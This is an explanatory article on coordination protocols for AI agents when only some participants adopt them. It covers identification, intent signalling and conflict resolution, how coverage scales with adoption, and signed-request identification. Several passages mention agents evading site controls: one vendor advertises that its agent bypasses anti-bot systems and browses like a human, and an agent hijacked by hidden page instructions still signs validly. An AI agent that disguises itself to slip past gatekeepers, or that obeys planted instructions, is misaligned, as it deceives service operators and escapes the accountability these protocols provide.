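# Coordination protocols for AI agents when only some participants adopt them

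## What coordination protocols for AI agents are, and what partial adoption means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, websites or other software. Companies sell agents that shop, book travel and edit code, and these agents interact on websites, in markets and through files that several of them can change. A coordination protocol is a shared set of messages and rules that lets agents from different developers identify themselves, announce what they intend to do and settle conflicts. Several such protocols exist, but their use is mostly voluntary, so one side of an interaction may follow a protocol that the other side has never implemented. Much of a protocol's value depends on what happens in those cases.

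Two purchasing agents, one buying for a hospital and the other for a law firm, might reach the same online shop within a minute of each other. Each needs forty office chairs, and the shop has fifty. The hospital's agent gives the name of the company that runs it and proof that it is buying for the hospital. The law firm's agent clicks through the product pages as a person would and gives no sign that it is software. The shop can check the hospital's agent against a register, let it order through a faster interface, and call someone if the order looks wrong. The only information the shop has about the law firm's agent is its network address and the contents of its basket.

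The hospital's agent then announces that it will order forty chairs as soon as the finance department approves, in about ten minutes. The law firm's agent announces nothing and puts forty chairs in its basket, so there are now claims on eighty chairs. If both agents had used the protocol, a rule would have settled the conflict, for example by favoring the earlier announcement or referring the dispute to a person. Because only the hospital's agent uses it, the shop must either hold chairs based on an announcement the law firm's agent never saw, or sell to whoever pays first, in which case the hospital's agent gained nothing by announcing its order.

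The example includes the three functions of a coordination protocol. Identification links an agent to a name, and through the name to somebody who is responsible for the agent. Intent signalling means announcing an intended action early enough for others to object or plan around it. Conflict resolution is a procedure for deciding between plans that cannot both go ahead. Malone and Crowston, in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, describe coordination as "managing dependencies among activities". Here the dependency comes from the limited stock of chairs, since what either agent can buy depends on what the other buys.

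If one company ran both agents and the shop, it would need no public protocol. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) distinguish closed systems, where all agents run under unified control, from open ones, where agents from many developers work together. The operator of a closed system can install the same protocol everywhere. In an open system, each developer decides independently whether to adopt a protocol, so partial adoption is normal.

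### Why exchanging messages is not yet coordination

*A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two protocols have become the most popular among developers, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) from the AI company Anthropic and Agent2Agent (A2A) from Google.

MCP connects an agent to a tool. A server lists the tools it offers, such as a product search, and the inputs each one takes. The agent's software sends a request with a tool's name and inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. In the July 2026 version, every request also includes the client software's name and version, which clients used to send only once, when the connection opened (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

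A2A connects one agent to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects: the agent card, the message, the task and the artifact. An agent that takes on work publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that lists its name, its skills, how to reach it and the proof of identity it requires from callers. Another agent reads the card and sends a message. It receives either a direct answer or a task, which is a numbered piece of work that passes through states such as working, input required, completed or rejected. The task's output is called an artifact. The caller never sees the other agent's tools, memory or plan. In Ghumare's example, a planning agent hands a routing job to a vendor's agent it has not dealt with before.

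Agents can exchange messages flawlessly in both protocols and still interfere with each other, partly because they may understand the same message differently. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed eighteen agent protocols and found that most handle delivery and format well but offer little help with checking that both sides understand a request the same way. Its example is an instruction to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask which Springfield, but current protocols deliver the instruction intact and have no built-in step for asking.

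Agents can also clash without having had any reason to communicate. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) describes two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose coding agents can both edit the same program. Alice's agent starts fixing a fault in how the login code checks for expired tokens, which involves two files. At the same time, Bob's agent starts removing duplication from the login code, which involves the same two files and a third. Both agents may call their tools correctly over MCP, but neither has delegated anything to the other, so A2A doesn't bring them into contact. Their edits then either collide visibly or, worse, merge into code that looks plausible but is inconsistent.

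MPAC, the protocol that Qian and colleagues propose, adds the missing steps. Each agent first announces its objective and the files it will touch. A coordinating program compares the announcements and, where they overlap, issues a conflict report, a structured record of who is involved and the type and severity of the conflict. The owners, or an arbiter they have agreed on, then decide what to do. Qian and colleagues overstate slightly when they call A2A a protocol for agents under a single owner, since Ghumare's planner and vendor have different owners. Their underlying point still holds, because in delegation one party asks and the other does the work, and neither Alice's agent nor Bob's is working for the other.

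### The agent infrastructure proposal

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats protocols like these as part of agent infrastructure, the technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how they interact with the world. Much safety research instead changes the agent itself, through training or instructions. The paper compares that work to driver training, and infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras.

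Their catalogue has nine parts under three headings. Attribution covers identity binding, certification and agent IDs. Identity binding links an agent to a legal person, such as a human or a company. Certification lets others check claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID uniquely identifies one instance of an agent, the copy that works for a particular user, and can carry that copy's certificates.

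Interaction is the largest group. It includes agent channels, which are separate routes into an online service for agents' traffic. They let the service set rules for agents, or suspend them in an emergency, without shutting out people. The group also includes commitment devices, such as escrow payments, which enforce promises between agents. Its other members are communication protocols and oversight layers, the latter of which let a person or a program stop an agent's action. The third group, response, consists of incident reports and rollbacks. A rollback undoes what an agent has done.

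Identification, as in the chair example, belongs to attribution. Intent signalling and conflict resolution draw on communication protocols, and on commitment devices when an announcement has to be binding. Chan and colleagues call infrastructure a platform for policies and norms, not a complete solution. An identity system can show whose agent did the damage, for example, but somebody still has to decide who pays for it. Chan and colleagues also expect problems from rival systems that don't recognise each other's IDs, which may benefit a dominant company, and from bad standards that are impractical to leave once everybody uses them. Adoption is a difficulty for all nine parts, but more so for some than for others.

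### Terms for partial adoption

A participant that implements a given protocol is an adopter, and one that does not is a non-adopter. The adoption share, written *p*, is the fraction of participants that are adopters, from 0 to 1. Between the two purchasing agents, *p* is 0.5. In larger settings, *p* is hard to interpret without knowing what is being counted. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026), a paper from the body that sets standards for the web, cites measurements by the firm HUMAN Security in which one product, the AI company Perplexity's Comet browser, produced 47.6% of agent traffic in June 2026. Perplexity's decision whether to adopt a protocol could therefore change *p* by almost 0.5 if *p* is measured by traffic, but very little if it is measured by number of companies.

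When *p* is low, what an adopter gains depends on the kind of benefit. A two-sided benefit requires both parties to an encounter to have adopted the protocol. Chan and colleagues treat communication protocols as the clear example, and they also include agent IDs, because an ID is useful only where somebody can recognise it. A one-sided benefit requires only one party to have adopted. Suppose two agents' requests would together overload a server, and the protocol requires an agent in this position to wait and try again. If either agent does so, both requests get through. An adopter gets a stand-alone benefit even if nobody else adopts. Oversight layers and rollbacks provide this kind of benefit, since they catch or repair an agent's mistakes whatever other agents do.

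A protocol with two-sided benefits becomes more valuable to each user as more people or agents use it, which economists call a network effect. This can create a critical mass, an adoption share above which adoption grows by itself and below which it shrinks.

A fallback rule sets what an adopter does when the other party does not answer in the protocol. The rule can be strict, as when an A2A client stops because it finds no connection method it can use in an agent's card. Engineers call this failing closed. The rule can also be lenient. An A2A request with no version number counts as version 0.3, an older version, and a server that still supports that version will handle it. The shop with fifty chairs needs a fallback rule too, and the rule it chooses determines whether the law firm loses anything by not answering in the protocol.

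The shop is also a gatekeeper, a party that controls access to something agents want and can set conditions for entry. Payment networks and the authorities that control an airspace are gatekeepers too. A gatekeeper can require agents to show an ID, but Chan and colleagues note that this is much harder for a service that also serves ordinary programs, which have no IDs, than for one that only agents visit. Many agents are heading for services of the harder kind. Le Hegaret recalls that a year earlier, agents were commonly expected to bypass the browser and use MCP servers and similar interfaces. Service providers have instead kept relying on their websites, partly because the browser already handles logins and lets the human step in. On a page meant for people, an agent that doesn't identify itself may be mistaken for a person.

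A mandate is a legal duty to adopt a protocol. It can apply to everyone or only to those who enter a defined place or activity. For example, aircraft in certain airspace must carry a transponder, a radio that answers radar queries with an identity code. A gatekeeper's condition applies only to those who want to enter, and it is effective only to the extent that the gatekeeper can detect and turn away participants that haven't adopted the protocol.

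### Four kinds of non-adopter

Most non-adopters look the same to an agent that uses the protocol, because it does not receive the message it expects. Their reasons for not adopting differ, and a remedy that works for one group can be useless for another.

Some developers have not heard of the protocol. Flanagan (2026) remarks in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that new groups and specifications in this field seem to appear almost weekly. A developer can also drop out by accident. The A2A project changed the address of the agent card in July 2025, so a developer who follows an early guide may publish the card where current software does not look for it. These developers need information or, better, software libraries that turn the protocol on by default.

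Other developers don't adopt a protocol because it takes too much work. Predoaia and colleagues built the same small team of agents twice, once on MCP and once on A2A. A2A offered more ready-made support for long, many-step exchanges but was substantially more complex. They tested only one narrow task, so the gap may differ elsewhere. A developer put off by this complexity already knows about the protocol, so a publicity campaign won't change their decision, but a simpler version or a subsidy might.

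A third group gains by staying out. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products would not be allowed to use Amazon's store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, the text that identifies software to a website, that would have let Amazon recognize and block its shopping assistant. Amazon sued and won a preliminary injunction, which a federal appeals court lifted on 4 August 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court let that ruling stand in September.

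Perplexity might be persuaded to identify its agents if staying silent became less advantageous. Free software and good documentation would not have persuaded it. A gatekeeper can give identified agents better access or slow down unidentified ones, and it can commit to not blocking an agent merely for saying what it is.

The last group only pretends to adopt the protocol. The developer fills in the client name in an MCP request, and nothing in the text itself prevents a false entry. Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues recall TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and cite evidence that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than sites without the certificate. The remedy is to verify claims by overseeing the certifiers and using cryptographic proof of identity. Web Bot Auth, a working group at the internet standards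 body IETF, is developing such proof for automated visitors to websites. Rewards for adoption encourage fakery, because a false ID becomes more valuable as IDs bring more benefits.

Because the groups are hard to tell apart when they meet, any single fallback rule will mishandle some of them. A shop that blocks every silent agent stops evaders, but it also stops agents whose developers followed an old guide, and it lets a good forgery through.

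### Partial compliance

A participant can also adopt a protocol in full and then break its rules. This is partial compliance, which is different from partial adoption, so the adoption share can be 1 even if agents break the rules every day. If Bob's agent announces that it will edit two files and then edits five, it has sent a valid message and identified itself correctly, but it has not done what it announced.

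Some protocols are not designed to ensure compliance. Another IETF group, AI Preferences, is working out how publishers can state whether AI systems may use their content for training and other purposes. Flanagan points out that the group does not try to enforce those preferences or to establish whether an AI system has respected them. A company's software could read a publisher's refusal correctly and still collect the pages. Commitment devices can make agents more likely to keep their promises, but they don't guarantee it. Chan and colleagues consider a device that alters an agent so that it will carry out a promised action, but note that the user could still shut the agent down.

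Proof of identity guards against faked identities, but it does little against an agent that gives its true name and breaks the rules. Somebody has to compare what agents announced with what they did, and impose consequences when the two differ. Adoption helps because an adopter that breaks its word leaves an ID and an announcement that an injured party can use, while a non-adopter may leave only a network address. This evidence also gives anyone who plans to break the rules a reason not to adopt.

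## How the benefit of a protocol grows with the share of adopters

A protocol's coverage is the share of encounters in which enough of the parties have adopted it for it to work. Coverage can differ widely from the adoption share *p*, which is the share of participants that have adopted the protocol. When 30% of agents have adopted a protocol, its coverage may be 9% or 51%, depending on whether it needs both parties to have adopted it or only one.

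### Coverage when agents meet at random

Suppose that agents meet at random, so that adopters and non-adopters are equally likely to meet an adopter. The chance that both agents in a pair have adopted the protocol is then *p*², which is the coverage of a protocol with two-sided benefits. A protocol with one-sided benefits fails only when neither agent has adopted it, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)², so its coverage is 1 − (1 − *p*)². If a task requires all *n* of its agents to have adopted the protocol, coverage is *p*ⁿ.

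| Adoption share | Both of two must adopt | One of two is enough | All of five must adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 19% | 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 51% | 0.24% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 99% | 59% |

A one-sided protocol gains the most coverage from early adopters. When the share of adopters, *p*, rises from 0.1 to 0.2, its coverage rises from 19% to 36%. Two-sided coverage rises only from 1% to 4% over the same range, but from 64% to 81% as *p* goes from 0.8 to 0.9. A protocol that requires all five members of a group to adopt it covers half of such groups only when about 87% of agents have adopted it.

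None of these curves has a threshold at which the protocol suddenly starts to work. Many people wrongly believed that the contact-tracing apps of the Covid-19 pandemic had one. *Digital contact tracing/notification for SARS-CoV-2* (2023) describes an "odd obsession" with 60% adoption as the threshold. The apps recorded nearby phones running the same app, so they covered a contact only if both people had it. If people met at random, 60% adoption would cover 36% of contacts. Germany's app, which about 34% of the population used, would cover about 12%, a low share but well above zero.

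The steep group curve also applies to a chain of agents, because a message passed through several agents stops at the first one that fails to handle it. Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, simulated this on a 1,005-member contact network taken from real email traffic, and on samples of 50 and 250 of its members. An agent sent out requests to find others that shared its interest. Adopters first read messages that carried a refundable deposit, while non-adopters read everything in order of arrival. The researchers added so much unwanted mail that non-adopters missed every genuine request.

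With half the agents adopting, requests sent directly found 42% to 53% as many matching agents as under full adoption. Only the recipient has to have adopted the inbox, so one would expect a result near *p*. When agents had to forward the requests, the figure dropped to 26% in the smallest network, 10% in the middle one and 5% in the largest. Forwarded requests took about 2.9, 3.2 and 3.7 steps on average in the three networks, and raising 0.5 to those powers gives 13%, 11% and 8%. The formula therefore gets the pattern roughly right but not the exact numbers. The set-up also helps the formula fit, because non-adopters could never pass on a request by luck, as they sometimes would with less spam.

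### Which curve each function follows

When two agents each want to know who the other is, identification follows *p*², because both must carry IDs and be able to check them. Many encounters are instead between an agent and a service, and identification then depends on the share of agents that carry IDs multiplied by the share of services that can check them. If 60% of shopping agents carry IDs and 10% of shops can check them, identification works in 6% of visits. A single shop that starts checking IDs can identify the agent in 60% of its own visits, and that figure rises linearly with the share of agents that carry IDs. One large gatekeeper can therefore do more for identification than many small adopters.

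Intent signalling also requires at least two adopters, because an announcement is useful only if another agent can receive it and act on it. For two agents, the benefit again grows as *p*². For larger groups, it depends on whether announcements from only some of the agents are useful. Five coding agents working on the same program form ten pairs, and at *p* = 0.3 an average of 9% of those pairs can exchange announcements. This helps an agent that is only trying to avoid as many collisions as it can. An agent that must be certain nobody else will touch a file needs announcements from all the others, and at the same *p*, all five agents have adopted the protocol in only 0.24% of groups.

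Conflict resolution can follow either curve. A procedure with an arbiter works only if every party accepts the ruling, so its coverage is *p*² for two agents and *p*ⁿ for *n*. A rule that tells adopters to give way works if only one of two agents waits, as with the two requests to an overloaded server, so its coverage is 1 − (1 − *p*)². The rule must also cover encounters between two adopters, who may otherwise both wait, try again at the same moment and collide again. Random waiting times are one solution.

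A designer can therefore sometimes choose how a protocol's benefit grows with adoption. At low adoption, a crude rule for giving way may prevent more damage than a careful arbitration procedure, because it also works with agents that don't implement it. In encounters with those agents, however, the adopter always has to wait.

### One controlled car among twenty

In some systems, a single adopter can help a whole group. The clearest experiments come from road traffic. In dense traffic, one driver brakes a little, the driver behind brakes slightly harder, and after enough cars somebody stops completely. This creates a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards along the road, even without an accident or a narrow stretch.

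Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 cars on a circular track 260 metres long. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead and to close any gap that opened. A stop-and-go wave appeared after 79 seconds. At 126 seconds, the researchers switched one car to automatic speed control, with a person still steering. The car tried to hold a steady speed close to the average of the traffic, slowing down only when safety required it. A car driven this way covers the same distance in the same time as one that repeatedly speeds up and stops, but the gap in front of it absorbs the stops of the cars ahead, so the driver behind has much less to react to.

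The best results came at a target speed of 7.5 metres per second. Compared with the period when the wave was present, the standard deviation of speed across all cars fell by 81%, and fuel use fell from 24.6 to 14.1 litres per 100 kilometres. Hard braking dropped from 8.58 to 0.12 events per car per kilometre, and 14% more cars passed per hour. When the researchers raised the target to 8 metres per second, slightly faster than the traffic could move, a wave returned. It also returned after they gave the driver back control of the speed.

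In another run, a trained driver followed the same strategy without automation, and fuel use fell by 22%. A further run used 22 cars and a controller that calculated the target speed from the car's own measurements. Fuel use fell by 28%, but the number of cars passing per hour also fell, by 2.5%. These are single runs of seven to ten minutes, and each percentage compares the wave with the best period under control, so they are stronger evidence that the method can work than of how much fuel it saves.

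One car can also affect traffic unusually easily on a ring, because nobody can overtake and the wave always comes round again. In November 2022, researchers continued this line of work with 100 cars of three makes on Interstate 24, a four-lane motorway near Nashville. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. A central program combined live traffic data with reports from the cars and sent them target speeds over the mobile network. Software in each car then adjusted its speed through the cruise control, taking into account the car in front. The other drivers needed no equipment or instructions.

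Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023, *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*) followed one of these cars through the morning rush hour on 16 November, using trajectories from roadside cameras. The variance of speed was 52% lower among cars up to 400 metres behind it than among those up to 1,400 metres in front. Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back, and across the full 1,400 metres behind the car, the variance was 5% higher than in front. These measurements come from one car passing through one wave, though in a lane without a controlled car the wave continued undisturbed.

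The team expected controlled cars to make up 1% to 3% of the traffic. If a group of *n* needs only one adopter, and adopters are a share *p* of all participants, the protocol works in 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of randomly formed groups. A random run of 22 cars would then include a controlled one 20% of the time at a share of 1%, and 49% of the time at 3%. At the same shares, a protocol that needed both cars in a pair to adopt it would work in fewer than one pair in a thousand.

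The savings on real roads are less certain. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) reports that waves on the ring tracks were about ten times as dense as those on real motorways. It cites a road test by Jang and colleagues, with several controlled vehicles, that reported 12% to 16% less carbon dioxide. The paper's own calculation takes nine weeks of peak-hour data from Interstate 24 and replaces each recorded path with a smoother one that never falls more than a tenth of a mile behind. Passenger cars would then emit 9.8% to 14.1% less carbon dioxide, depending on the lane. The calculation assumes that smoothing succeeds and does not estimate how many controlled cars that would take.

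Warning messages between vehicles follow the two-sided curve. When a car brakes hard, it can warn a car behind it by radio only if both have the equipment. If 5% of cars have it, roughly the share on the ring track, a warning can pass in one pair out of 400. American regulators proposed requiring these radios in new cars but later abandoned the plan.

### Why help for non-adopters weakens the motive to adopt

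Coverage is an average over all agents, but a developer deciding whether to adopt a protocol will look at what adoption changes for its own agents. With two-sided benefits, an adopter gets the benefit in a share *p* of its encounters and a non-adopter never gets it, so adopting adds the benefit in that share. With one-sided benefits, an adopter gets the benefit in every encounter, but a non-adopter also gets it when it meets an adopter. Adopting therefore adds the benefit in only 1 − *p* of encounters, which is 70% at *p* = 0.3 and 10% at *p* = 0.9.

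Latecomers therefore have the least reason to join the protocol that helps most people early on. With a two-sided protocol, the reason to join is weak at first and grows as more participants adopt it. Whether adoption spreads or stalls also depends on how much money or effort it takes to adopt the protocol.

This arithmetic assumes that both parties gain equally from an encounter, which favours one-sided protocols. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, modelled a case where the gains are unequal. Two households want to run an appliance at the same time of day. If both do, high demand pushes up the price, and each incurs a loss of 1. If one moves to a less convenient time, it loses 1.5 and the other loses nothing. The total loss falls from 2 to 1.5, but the household that moved is worse off than if it had stayed. If they took turns over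 many days, each would lose about 0.75 a day on average.

Perera and colleagues gave the agents in one population an extra internal reward when their cooperation coincided with lower costs for everyone, and left the other population unchanged. Both populations had lower costs than if neither had changed. But when further encounters were less likely, the non-adopters gained more, because the adopters were more willing to begin by moving. Adopting was still worthwhile in this model, where it costs nothing, but if the agent cost money, a household might reasonably prefer that its neighbour buy one.

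The motive to adopt is weaker still on the road, because the drivers behind a controlled car get nearly the same smooth ride as its owner without buying anything. Other drivers may even make the owner's journey worse. Smoothing a traffic wave can require a gap of up to 320 metres, and Ji and colleagues note that in earlier field experiments other cars moved into the gap and impatient drivers tailgated. A car manufacturer would have trouble selling this feature on its benefit to the buyer, however much it helps traffic as a whole.

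### When adopters mostly meet each other

The formulas so far assume that agents meet at random. To model clustering, suppose that a fraction *h* of encounters is reserved for agents of the same kind and the rest are random. All meetings are random when *h* = 0, and adopters meet only other adopters when *h* = 1. An adopter meets another adopter with probability *p* + *h*(1 − *p*). Multiplying by *p*, the share of agents that are adopters, gives a two-sided coverage of *p*² + *h* · *p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%, more than twice the 9% under random meeting.

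The contact rates in *The impact of homophily on digital proximity tracing* (Burgio, Steinegger and colleagues, 2021) lead to the same formula. The paper cites Swiss pandemic data in which about 20% of the population used the contact-tracing app, but around 70% of app users' contacts also used it. That corresponds to an *h* of about 0.63, and the app would have covered 14% of contacts, compared with 4% if users and non-users had mixed at random.

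Clustering lowers one-sided coverage by the same amount that it raises two-sided coverage. With the same *p* and *h*, one-sided coverage falls from 51% to 40.5%, because adopters more often meet other adopters, who don't need their help.

A two-sided protocol, which works only when both agents have adopted it, can cover far more encounters when its adopters are concentrated than when they are spread out. Suppose 1,000 agents are split evenly among ten marketplaces and deal only with others in the same marketplace, and 100 of them adopt the protocol. If the adopters are spread evenly, the protocol covers about 1% of encounters. If they are all in one marketplace, it covers every encounter there, which is 10% of the total. For tasks that need five adopters, the figures are roughly 0.001% and 10%. A one-sided protocol, which needs only one adopter per encounter, does better when adopters are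 spread out, covering about 19% of encounters rather than 10%.

Burgio and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a model of an epidemic. When 30% of people used the app and each infected person initially infected 1.5 others, more mixing between users and non-users always meant more infections. When most people used the app, mixing could help end the outbreak, because scattered users protected the people around them. Vaccination, which works even if only one of two people in contact has it, always benefited from mixing.

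Which agents adopt a protocol can matter as much as how many. *Optimising the mitigation of epidemic spreading through targeted adoption of contact tracing* (2021) found that, at low adoption, contact-tracing apps reduced infections significantly more when users were chosen by their position in the contact network. A protocol's promoters might likewise do better to recruit agents that deal with many others, such as those run by large marketplaces, than an equal number that deal with few.

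Clustering also strengthens the motive to adopt. At *p* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.5, a two-sided protocol works in 65% of an adopter's encounters, instead of the 30% without clustering. With a one-sided protocol, clustering means non-adopters meet fewer adopters to benefit from, so the advantage of adopting rises from 70% of encounters to 85%.

### Why AI agents rarely meet at random

AI agents adopt a protocol in blocks, because a developer that adds it to a product adds it for all users at once. When the product is as widely used as Comet, *p* jumps, and agents from the same developer may meet in the same places.

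Agents also choose many of their partners. An agent that delegates work over A2A looks for others that publish an agent card, so nearly all its partners are adopters and *h* is close to 1. A developer who looked only at delegated work would conclude that everybody uses the protocol. In conflicts over a shared file or the last chairs in a shop, the agents did not choose each other, so *h* may be much lower. One protocol can thus have several values of *h*, and any single figure is a guess until somebody measures which agents interact with each other.

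Some agents will avoid adopters on purpose. An agent that wants to stay anonymous will prefer shops that don't ask for an ID, so the shops that do ask will see fewer problems while the harm moves to other shops. *Digital contact tracing/notification for SARS-CoV-2* argues that the adoption rate that matters for apps is the rate among people likely to become infected. For agents, it is the rate among those likely to cause harm. At *p* = 0.9, a two-sided protocol covers 81% of random encounters, but if half of all harmful encounters involve a non-adopter, it cannot prevent that half.

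## Identification, and what an agent's silence reveals

A shop usually wants to know whose agent it is dealing with before it decides anything else. Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is turning into a standard, lets an agent attach proof of its origin to every request. Most agents don't use it yet, so shops also have to decide how to treat requests without such proof.

### How Web Bot Auth works

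Websites have long recognised automated visitors by their user-agent strings and network addresses, but anyone can copy a user-agent string, and cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a replacement based on digital signatures. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

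The company that runs an agent, called its operator, generates a pair of keys. It signs requests with the private key, which it keeps secret. It publishes the public key in a key directory, a file at a fixed path on its domain. Anyone can use the public key to check the operator's signatures, but not to produce new ones.

The agent's software then signs each request and adds three headers, which are lines of text sent with it. The Signature-Agent header gives the address where the site can find the operator's keys. The Signature-Input header lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the signature's creation and expiry times, and a fingerprint of the key. The Signature header contains the signature.

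Every signature must cover the Signature-Agent header and at least the domain of the site the agent is visiting, so a signature for one shop is useless at another. If the signature covers nothing else, somebody who obtained a copy of the hospital agent's signed request for a product page could attach the same headers to an order for forty chairs at the same shop, and the signature would still be valid. An operator can prevent this by also signing the page's path and the type of request. The contents of an order remain unprotected unless the agent adds and signs a digest, a short code computed from those contents. Meunier and Major made the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages.

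An expiry time limits how long anyone can reuse a copied signature. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it does not check whether a signature has been used before.

When a signed request arrives, the shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, looks for the key in its stored copy of the operator's directory. If it has no copy, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection. It then checks the signature and the expiry time. The request is verified if every check passes, invalid if one fails, and unverified if the shop cannot get the information it needs, for example because the operator's server is down. Such an outage affects all of the operator's agents at once. Meunier and Major advise sites not to treat an unverified request as either verified or invalid.

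The shop must store each key with the address where it found the key. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key on its own domain, visit the shop once so that the shop stores the key, and then sign requests that name OpenAI's domain. The signature would match a stored key, so the shop would attribute the requests to OpenAI.

Jonathan Hoyland raised a related worry, recorded in minutes published by the IETF (2025), that anyone can host somebody else's public key. Under the current draft, a copied key is of little use. The copier cannot sign with it, and cannot relabel another operator's requests because the signature covers the directory's address.

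Theft of the private key is more serious, because the protocol gives an operator no way to revoke a key. The operator can only remove the key from its directory and wait for each site's stored copy to expire. With the settings in the draft's sample directory, that could take a day, during which the thief can keep signing new requests. Routine replacement is easier. Sites recognise an operator by its directory's address, so the operator can publish a new key beside the old one without losing its identity.

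### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the request holds a private key matching a public key at a particular web address. Meunier and Major point out that it does not show which company runs the agent and is no evidence of good intentions or of permission to make the request.

In practice, a site will often know the operator because the address belongs to a familiar company or Cloudflare has vetted it, but that knowledge comes from outside the protocol. An operator with a bad record can register a new domain and start again, which the protocol is not designed to prevent. The protocol mainly lets a site recognize a source it has dealt with before. If a shop has received two hundred trouble-free orders from agents that sign with keys from one address, it can tell when another order comes from the same source, even if it knows nothing else about it.

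The signer may also be a different company from the agent's developer. In August 2025, Cloudflare created a category of "signed agents" for software that end users direct. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that the company hosting the agent's browser signs the requests, so one signature can stand for the agents of many customers. The website then sees the intermediary, not the user, as Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) points out.

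In the chair example, Web Bot Auth can provide something close to the name of the hospital agent's operator, but it does not cover proof that the hospital delegated the purchase. The agent can also add and sign a header that states what it intends to do. The signature would show who made the statement, but not whether the statement was true or the agent was safe. If hidden instructions on a web page hijacked the agent, its software would still produce valid signatures.

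### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent general-purpose agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. It did not test how the agents behaved.

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Supports MCP | 20 |
| Supports A2A | 6 |
| Publishes a stable user-agent string and network addresses | 7 |
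| Imitates an ordinary browser | 6 |
| Signs its requests | 1 |
| Has no documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the index that signed its requests. But the index covers only 30 products, and Lee had already named Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as signers in August 2025. Some of the 21 agents without a documented practice may disclose what they are, since a developer can build in disclosure without writing about it.

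Twenty agents have MCP and one has signatures, probably because of who benefits. MCP gives a developer's agent access to existing tools, while a signature mostly helps the website, and only if the website checks it.

Imitating a browser can also be innocent. Many agents run on Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser, and Meunier and Major note that an agent may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. But Staufer and colleagues found that Browser Use, a company in the index, advertises that its agent bypasses anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

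More operators adopted signatures in 2026. Rijo reports that Google published instructions in May for checking its agent's signatures, but that the company calls the system experimental, signs only some requests and advises websites to keep relying mainly on network addresses. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs their browser traffic. Visa and Mastercard have worked with Cloudflare on agent payment schemes that use the same kind of signature. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October without announcing it. Few of Muse's requests were signed by the end of the month.

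These companies are building on an unfinished standard. The IETF formed the working group in October 2025 to let automated clients prove which company or product they belong to (*WG Action*). At a meeting the following month, several participants objected to the proposed documents and asked the group to define the problem first. The group adopted Meunier and Major's text as a working draft on 1 September 2026, but it is not yet an official IETF specification and its details may still change.

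No published figure seems to exist for the share of agent traffic that is signed. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to sites on its network is automated, but that includes search crawlers and other bots as well as AI agents. Google and Meta sign only some of their traffic, so counting the companies that sign would probably overstate adoption.

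### What a missing signature reveals

Suppose a shop receives 100 requests, of which 50 come from people, 40 from honest agents and 10 from abusive agents, such as ones that test stolen credit cards. If 90% of the honest agents sign their requests and none of the abusive ones do, 36 requests are signed. Of the 64 unsigned requests, 50 come from people, 4 from honest agents and 10 from abusive agents.

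If the shop could exclude requests from people, 10 of the remaining 14 unsigned requests would be abusive (71%), so a missing signature would be strong evidence of abuse. If the shop cannot tell people from agents, only 10 of the 64 unsigned requests are abusive (16%). The table shows how both percentages change with the share of honest agents that sign.

| Honest agents that sign | Abusive share of unsigned agent requests | Abusive share of all unsigned requests |
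|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 71% | 16% |
| 100% | 100% | 17% |

Even among agents, a missing signature is weak evidence of abuse until most honest agents sign. Among all visitors it stays weak even then, because the 50 people never sign. If 90% of honest agents signed, a shop that refused every unsigned request would stop the 10 abusive requests but also turn away 50 people and 4 honest agents.

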